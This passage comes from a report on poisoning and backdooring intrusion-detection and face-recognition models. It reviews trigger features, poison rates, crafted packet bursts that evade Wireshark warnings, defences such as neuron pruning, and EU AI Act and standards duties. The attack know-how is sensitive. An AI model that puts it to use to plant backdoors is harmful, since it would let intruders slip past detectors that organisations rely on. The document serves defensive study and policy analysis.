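Triggers in timing features, such as the longest gap between packets, needed much less poisoned data than triggers in packet rates. Spelter and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that packet rates span a wider range. CICFlowMeter divides the number of packets by the duration, and some connections last only a few microseconds. In the few sample records that FKIE-CAD prints, the rate runs from 0.02 to almost 118,000 packets per second. Rescaling such a feature for training puts most ordinary values very close together, so a trigger among them is hard to tell from clean data. Durations vary less because CICFlowMeter closes a flow after a fixed time.

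The researchers also put triggers in two features at once. When those features were the connection's duration and the total time between forward packets, the attack on the brute-force class succeeded 80% of the time at a poison rate of 0.002%. Against botnet traffic and distributed floods, it succeeded every time at 0.005%. Accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%.

They describe this as a large improvement over one feature, but the brute-force figure is almost the same as the 79% in the table, and they don't name the trigger that produced that 79%. The two features also often have the same value. They match whenever the first and last packets come from the same side, and in one of the sample records both are 4,046,191 microseconds. Two packet rates provide better evidence for combining features. Each was a weak trigger alone, but together they brought the success rate close to 100%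 even at the lowest poison rates tested.

### Records that no traffic could produce

Spelter and colleagues give the attacker "limited control over the training data" and no access to the inside of the network. They don't say whether the attacker also relabels attack records as benign or alters only records already labeled benign. Either way, the attacker must later send real traffic that produces the same numbers as the edited records, which may be harder than editing them.

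The sample record with the duration of 4,046,191 microseconds describes 14 packets in one direction and 7 in the other. The three packet rates follow from these numbers:

$$\frac{14}{4.046}=3.46,\qquad \frac{7}{4.046}=1.73,\qquad \frac{21}{4.046}=5.19.$$

If an attacker changes only the last rate to 9, the network can learn to treat the record as benign, but no real connection will produce that record. To reach 9 packets per second in live traffic, the attacker would have to send more packets or finish sooner, which would also change the other rates and several other features. The backdoor might not respond to the resulting record. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which tests evasion attacks on a related dataset, measures how often edited records break these relations between features and repeats the experiment with the relations enforced. Spelter and colleagues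 report no such check, so their success rates apply to edited records and may be too high for live traffic.

### Adding packets to a recording

Chathoth and Lee study an attacker who contributes harmless traffic from a single device. The attacker knows which features the detector uses but doesn't know its design and can't change labels. To avoid impossible records, Chathoth and Lee edit the packet recording before any program computes features from it.

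Crudely added packets would cause warnings in Wireshark, a common packet inspection program, about reused ports or replies to data that nobody sent. The attack therefore copies the headers of a real packet, changes the destination, and adds a short burst of these copies after the original. If the original is part of a two-way exchange, each added packet is a connection request, paired with a refusal that has the correct sequence number. Wireshark gave no warnings in the example shown. The trigger is the shift that these bursts cause in the averages and spreads the detector computes for the device's traffic.

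Chathoth and Lee write that 1% of the training data or less is enough, but their main results use 2%, and some other tests use up to 10%. In the test on one kind of attack, 2% would be about 25,600 of the 1.28 million packets, far more than the few hundred records Spelter and colleagues altered. However, one busy device can send that many packets quickly. When a single detector had to recognise several kinds of attack on household devices, the trigger worked 72% of the time.

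Chathoth and Lee compare the backdoor with an attacker who has no trigger and relabels attack traffic as benign, which required changing between 15% and 80% of the labels. The comparison somewhat favours the backdoor, because the relabelling has to make the detector miss every attack of that kind. A test of an unpoisoned detector on the same bursts would be a more useful comparison, but they don't report one. Severi's generated trigger often fooled an unpoisoned neural network, so some of the backdoor's success here may also be due to evasion.

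### Poison that ruins the whole detector

An attacker may poison training data simply to make a detector work badly. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) tested this indiscriminate poisoning on three datasets of traffic from household and industrial devices. They gave records false labels, inserted extreme values, added invented records, or edited attack records to resemble benign ones.

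False labels did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Neural networks and logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of the features, lost the most accuracy. Gradient boosting and random forests, which combine many decision trees, lost less. Invented records did little harm. The study doesn't give the poison rates, so it's unclear how much data such an attacker must control.

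Unlike Spelter's backdoors, a fall of that size would be noticeable to the owner, but smaller damage could go unnoticed if the owner checks only overall accuracy. On one of the three datasets, an unpoisoned random forest was 99.3% accurate but had an F1 score of only 74%, because it did badly on some of the less common classes. Poison aimed at one of those classes would barely change the overall accuracy.

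### Comparing a suspect network with a trusted one

Spelter and colleagues found that an owner can't find a backdoor just by changing one feature at a time and recording how small a change makes attack records pass as benign. They poisoned a network through the rate of backward packets, but 20 other features needed a smaller change. Changing one of them, the spread of the gaps between forward packets, by 0.48 on the rescaled values made 80% of attack records pass. They hadn't poisoned that feature, so an attacker who could set it freely would not need a backdoor.

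Their remedy is to run the same search on a second network with the same design, trained on a small set of data that the owner trusts. They train it by knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Features that are naturally sensitive should be sensitive in both networks, while a poisoned feature should differ. For each feature, let *d* be the difference between the networks in the smallest change needed, and *a* the difference in the highest success rate. The program divides each by the largest such difference for any feature, so both run from 0 to 1, and ranks the features by

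$$\text{score}=\frac{d+a+\sqrt{d^2+a^2}}{3}.$$

When they poisoned the connection's duration, that feature had *d* = 1 and *a* = 0.88, for a score of 1.07. The next feature scored 0.67. But when they poisoned the total of the gaps between backward packets, that feature scored 0.89 and came second to the backward packet rate, which scored 0.91. An owner going by these scores would have started with the wrong feature, though a closely related one.

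The score also can't show whether a backdoor exists. The feature with the largest difference always has *d* = 1, so the top score is at least 0.67 even when both networks are clean. Spelter and colleagues don't report a comparison of two clean networks, which would have shown how high the scores go by chance.

### Removing neurons and connections

Once the owner has identified the trigger, they can look for neurons that react much more strongly to records containing it. Spelter and colleagues switched these neurons off one after another until the backdoor stopped working, then trained the network a little more on clean data. On the brute-force class, this cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less at four of the five poison rates in the table. At 0.005%, the lowest rate at which the attack had always worked, 26% of attempts still succeeded. Spelter and colleagues don't explain this result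 or say how many networks they trained at each rate, so it may be due to chance in a single run. The method depends on finding the right trigger first.

Høyheim and colleagues use one procedure to find both the trigger and the connections that carry it. It relies on the network's neurons outputting zero for any negative sum and passing positive sums on unchanged. For a given record, the neurons at zero contribute nothing, so the network reduces to a weighted sum of the features. Each feature's contribution to the decision is therefore its value multiplied by its combined weight along the remaining paths. A feature with a value of 3 and a combined weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2.

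The program does this for every record that the detector classifies as benign and groups records with similar contributions. Poisoned records should form their own group, because the same feature determines how the detector classifies all of them. The program then zeroes the weights that lead from that feature into the paths the group uses most, which requires no retraining.

The test used a dataset of about 1.9 million flow records from a simulated small company. The trigger was the time-to-live, a counter in every packet that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually disappear. The attack planted it in 1% of the records and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. With the trigger in one feature, the poisoned detector caught 5.19% of the malicious connections that carried it. After the repair, it caught 90.91%, the same share as for malicious connections without the trigger.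 With the trigger in two features, the repair raised the share caught from zero to 90.48%.

This was an easy test because the highest time-to-live in clean connections was between 62 and 64, and the trigger set it to 66. Listing the values would have exposed thousands of odd records. The method also needs data that contains the trigger, which the buyer of a finished detector may not have. It can't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless quirk of the data, so an analyst has to judge whether a feature should affect the detector's output as much as it does.

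### Errors already in the data

The researchers who ran these experiments assumed that the datasets were sound to begin with. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen checked CICIDS2017, the predecessor of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and had to rebuild or relabel more than 20% of it. CICFlowMeter ended a flow when one side signalled that it had finished sending, before the other side had done the same. The last few packets then became a separate record, and such records made up 25.9% of the dataset. The labels depended only on the addresses and the time of day, so an infected computer's attempts to reach its controller counted as botnet traffic even when they were refused, as two in three were.

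A classifier trained on the original data had partly learned to recognise the refusals. Its F1 score for botnet traffic was 0.60 and rose to 0.99 on the corrected data. Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times, even though a fifth of the dataset had been corrected, so it is unlikely to reveal a few hundred poisoned records.

The newer dataset has similar faults. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found errors in its attacks, features, documentation and labels, and published a rebuilt version. According to *NetSentry* (2022), the original dataset's password-guessing attacks on file servers went to closed ports, and the recordings contain only connection requests and refusals. These attacks belong to the class used for the brute-force figures above. If such a connection has one packet in each direction, the total time between its forward packets is zero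 by definition, so that feature cannot contain a timing trigger.

*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the traffic within most of the attack classes is nearly identical. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a classifier using a single feature could separate several kinds of attack from all other traffic almost perfectly. Randomly splitting such data puts near-copies of the same connection in both the training and test sets. The Neris botnet traffic that Severi and colleagues used was somewhat more varied, which makes their results a little more convincing.

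Repeated records also affect the poison rate. The corrected CICIDS2017 has 159,023 records of port scans, in which an attacker tries one port after another. After *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed duplicates and records with conflicting labels, 7,695 were left. An attacker who alters 0.001% of a dataset like this may control a much larger share of its distinct examples. Hardly any clean records contain unusual values that would contradict the poisoned ones. This may partly explain Spelter's low rates, and the attack might need more poison in varied traffic. The test was not repeated on the rebuilt dataset.

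### Traffic from another network

None of these researchers trained a poisoned detector on one network's data and tested the trigger on another's. Chathoth and Lee came closest by poisoning one household device's traffic and finding that the trigger worked in malicious traffic from other devices, but all the traffic came from the same test network.

A trigger may not carry over for several reasons. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) points out that different programs can compute different values for the same feature from the same packets. For instance, the repaired CICFlowMeter joins leftover packets to the connection they belong to, which increases the connection's recorded duration, so a trigger based on the old durations might no longer match. A time-to-live trigger depends on the number of routers between the attacker and the sensor, so the attacker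 has to find out that number to allow for it.

Even patterns that nobody planted don't always transfer between datasets. Flood and colleagues could identify one kind of flooding attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 almost perfectly from a single feature, a buffer size that the sender announces when it connects. The same institute included the same attack in CICIDS2017, but a classifier using that feature detected none of those floods. A detector trained on only one of these datasets might therefore perform so badly on a real network that nobody would keep it, with or without a backdoor.

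The more plausible victim is an organisation that trains a detector on a public dataset and then fine-tunes it on its own traffic. Høyheim and colleagues expect armed forces to do this, because they have few labelled attacks of their own. The backdoor would have to survive the fine-tuning, but these experiments tested fine-tuning only after removing the suspicious neurons.

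## Legal duties and the public record of attacks

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention data poisoning. It requires suppliers of certain AI systems to guard against poisoning, but not before December 2027. Even then, the duty probably won't cover most doors that use facial recognition or most network intrusion detectors.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, suppliers of these systems must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. The same sentence covers evasion and what the Act calls model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components. This would include a hidden backdoor in a downloaded face network, like the one Yao and colleagues built.

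The article requires only that the measures suit the circumstances and the risks. It does not specify a poison rate that a system must withstand, or any test or defence. One supplier might check only the hashes of its training pictures, while another also searches the finished network for triggers, and both could argue that they had complied.

It's also unclear how far the article covers insiders. Its general security duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and an employee whose job includes adding staff photographs is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. But the sentence on poisoning doesn't specify an attacker, so it may cover insiders.

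Another paragraph requires suppliers of systems that keep learning after they are sold to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Updating a face template from its own matches creates this kind of feedback loop, although the paragraph seems to have been written to address unfair or mistaken outputs rather than deliberate poisoning by an intruder.

Suppliers often build on other people's components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended text, a supplier and the maker of a component must agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. This doesn't apply to makers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A supplier that starts from an open-source face recognition network therefore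 has to check it without a right to the maker's help.

### A door and a crowd

Annex III of the Act lists remote biometric identification among the high-risk uses, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be. A door that reads Alice's badge and compares her face with her template is exempt.

A face recognition door system that works without badges is a harder case because it searches all its stored templates to identify a person. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also exempt it, because identification is remote only if it happens without the person's active involvement. Somebody who steps up to a door camera is actively involved. One of the Commission's examples is a power plant entrance that compares each face with a database of everyone allowed in.

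The guidelines and the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, show where the line falls:

| System | High-risk as remote identification |
|---|---|
| Passport gate that compares a traveller with the photograph in their passport | No |
| The same gate, if it also searches a criminal database | Yes |
| Power plant entrance that searches a database of permitted people | No |
| Corridor that recognises registered visitors as they walk through | No |
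| Stadium entrance where visitors step up to a camera that looks for banned fans | No |
| Cameras on stadium walls that identify people after an incident | Yes |

Putting up a sign about the stadium cameras would not change their classification, because that depends on whether people take part in the identification, and knowing about it does not count as taking part.

The distinction reflects the harms the Act is meant to prevent. Remote identification can track large numbers of people without their cooperation, and its errors can discriminate against some groups. In the Commission's view, a system that checks a willing person at a door is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights. That is a reasonable view of the employees' rights, but it has little to do with how much damage an intruder could do inside a power plant.

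Such a door might still be high-risk because Annex III also covers safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives camera systems that directly protect an electricity site's perimeter as a high-risk example, but the biometrics page lists face recognition for entry to electricity facilities as out of scope. Strictly, that only means the door doesn't count as remote identification, so a supplier can't be sure that it is exempt altogether.

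The guidelines could also change. The European Commission published them for comment before adopting a final version, according to a notice in its companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026).

### Detectors on a power grid

The exemption is clearer for intrusion detection systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, links safety components to failures that could endanger life and health on a large scale, but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The Commission applies this exclusion to software that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for anomalies and alerts security staff, even though an undetected intruder on those networks could be dangerous.

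In the Commission's example, the detector works independently of the systems that control the grid. A detector that could disconnect control equipment by itself would be harder to describe as purely for cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that AI outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, for example in aviation or rail.

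Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software, and its list of important products includes biometric readers and intrusion detection systems. Suppliers must protect data and programs against unauthorised changes, but the law has no rule specific to poisoned training data. Under its original timetable, its main duties apply from December 2027.

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap for high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes how machine learning researchers often treat poisoning as a matter of robustness. Article 15 of the AI Act puts it under cybersecurity instead. Since the July 2026 amendment, the AI Act has treated a high-risk product as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. A supplier may be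 able to meet its duty on poisoning this way, to the extent that its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers poisoning.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

The amendment moved the compliance deadline for suppliers of systems for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For suppliers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the deadline from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, Article 15 therefore does not yet bind anyone, including the makers of systems that identify people in crowds.

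A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It isn't clear when retraining a network on new data would count as a significant change.

The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard can presume it has met the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

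The most important standard for poisoning is the draft prEN 18282. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as covering measures against poisoned training data and pre-trained components, with objective criteria for judging technical solutions. The German standards body put the draft out for public comment until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Until a final version exists, suppliers have to decide for themselves which measures are appropriate.

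### Advice that nobody has to follow

Official guidance is more concrete than Article 15 but voluntary. In NIST's catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues review defences such as filtering the training data, reconstructing triggers from a trained network and checking downloads against published hashes, and discuss their limits.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI data security. They recommend that organisations record where their data comes from, verify it with hashes, control access to it and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. They also advise checking for suspicious data before training, and warn about the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues studied.

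The experiments in the earlier sections give some idea of what these measures would achieve:

| Recommended measure | Attack it could stop | Attack it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking hashes | Pictures swapped after a domain changed hands | Poison that was there when the publisher computed the hashes |
| Signing changes and restricting access | Edits to a detector's stored training records | Connections from an infected laptop |
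| Looking for anomalies before training | Feature collision | Gradient matching |
| Reconstructing triggers | Backdoors that respond to dot stickers, in most cases | Backdoors that respond to sunglasses or a bandana |

Most of this advice is about showing that data is authentic, which helps little when an attacker poisons a detector by sending traffic. The sensor records the attacker's connections correctly, so the hashes, signatures and record of origin are genuine. Limiting how much of the training data comes from any one computer would be more useful against this kind of attack.

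A buyer can make some of these measures binding by writing them into a contract. For a door controlled by facial recognition, the most useful terms would probably require the supplier to list the datasets and pre-trained networks it used and to prove that it checked their hashes.

### What an accuracy test can miss

Article 15 also requires suppliers to declare how accurate their systems are. For face recognition, the usual figures are the false acceptance rate and the share of genuine pairs that the system fails to match. NIST's ongoing test measures both on large collections of photographs, so it can find a backdoor only if the trigger appears in them.

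The chance of this is easy to estimate for an all-to-one backdoor, in which any two faces with the trigger match. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the test photographs contain the trigger, independently of who is in them. Both pictures in a pair then contain it with a probability of *q*², so the backdoor adds about *q*² to the false acceptance rate. NIST's default rate is one in a million, which gives:

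| Test photographs with the trigger | Added false acceptance rate | Compared with the default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | One hundredth |

A backdoor that responds to any pair of sunglasses could therefore ruin a network's results if the collection included enough people wearing them. The trigger that Le Roux and colleagues used, a beige sticky note held beside the face, would have no measurable effect because hardly anybody holds one in a border photograph. This kind of test is unlikely to detect a backdoor triggered by an unusual object.

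Tests of liveness checks have a similar gap. A tester can present printed photographs, videos and masks, but a poisoned liveness check could reject all of these and accept only fakes that carry the trigger. Spelter and colleagues showed with their backdoored networks that testing an intrusion detector on data without the trigger also does not reveal the backdoor.

A laboratory test also can't cover what happens after installation. In the experiments with printed patches, insiders attacked commercial devices by enrolling in disguise. The suppliers' networks could have been flawless and any certificates for them accurate, but the building's database would still have contained a bad template.

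Certification could be more useful if it covered how the supplier obtained its data and who can change the templates. Testers could also add common accessories to the test photographs and check whether the system begins to match strangers. This would find some crude backdoors, but testers can't try every possible object and pattern.

### Attacks on real systems

There is no well-known public case of an attacker poisoning the training data of a deployed face recognition or intrusion detection system. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US non-profit MITRE, contains several cases that are easy to mistake for one. Some are real incidents, and others are exercises by researchers.

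The most serious face recognition case in ATLAS is a fraud in China that began in 2018. Two people bought photographs and personal details, turned the photographs into videos and used a modified phone to feed these to a tax authority's identity check. They then issued fake invoices and collected about $77 million. They deceived an already trained system with false input, so the attack was closer to evasion than to poisoning. In another ATLAS case, an evasion attack, MITRE's own team used a physical pattern to make a commercial face identification service misidentify someone.

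In the closest case for network traffic, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks trained a copy of a detector for malware's control traffic, then used it to work out changes that would get malicious traffic past the original. They did not alter the original's training data.

ATLAS also includes a case involving VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies share the results. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had uploaded many altered versions of a sample, and several companies' products labelled them as ransomware even though many of the files could no longer run. The uploads contaminated a real source of training data for malware classifiers, but those classifiers inspect files, not network traffic. The contamination also probably caused false alarms on harmless files, which is the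 opposite of a backdoor's effect.

Poisoning has affected other kinds of deployed AI. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abusive messages within a day of its release, and the company shut it down. The nearest equivalent in face recognition may be Fawkes, whose users altered their photographs in the hope of corrupting face databases, but no one has published a measurement of how many of these photographs reached a real database or had any effect there.

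The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because a successful one would be hard to recognise. If a poisoned matcher let in an intruder, the log would show an ordinary match with an employee. The owner would have to find out that the employee was elsewhere and then distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary false acceptance, perhaps without access to the supplier's training data. A missed network intrusion is just as ambiguous, since every detector misses some intrusions. Companies that did find poisoned data might prefer not to disclose it. The search for replaced images on expired domains found no attack either, but it covered only part of two datasets.

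The lack of public reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if each attack is likely to become public. If, for illustration, each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance that none had become public after 20 attacks, and a 0.6% chance after 100. So if the 5% is about right, successful poisoning of these systems is probably not common, but a handful of cases could easily have gone unreported.

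Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Following an employee through a door or stealing a password is usually easier than poisoning a dataset and waiting for a supplier to train on it. This could change if other ways in become harder, or if more operators automatically retrain their systems on outside data.
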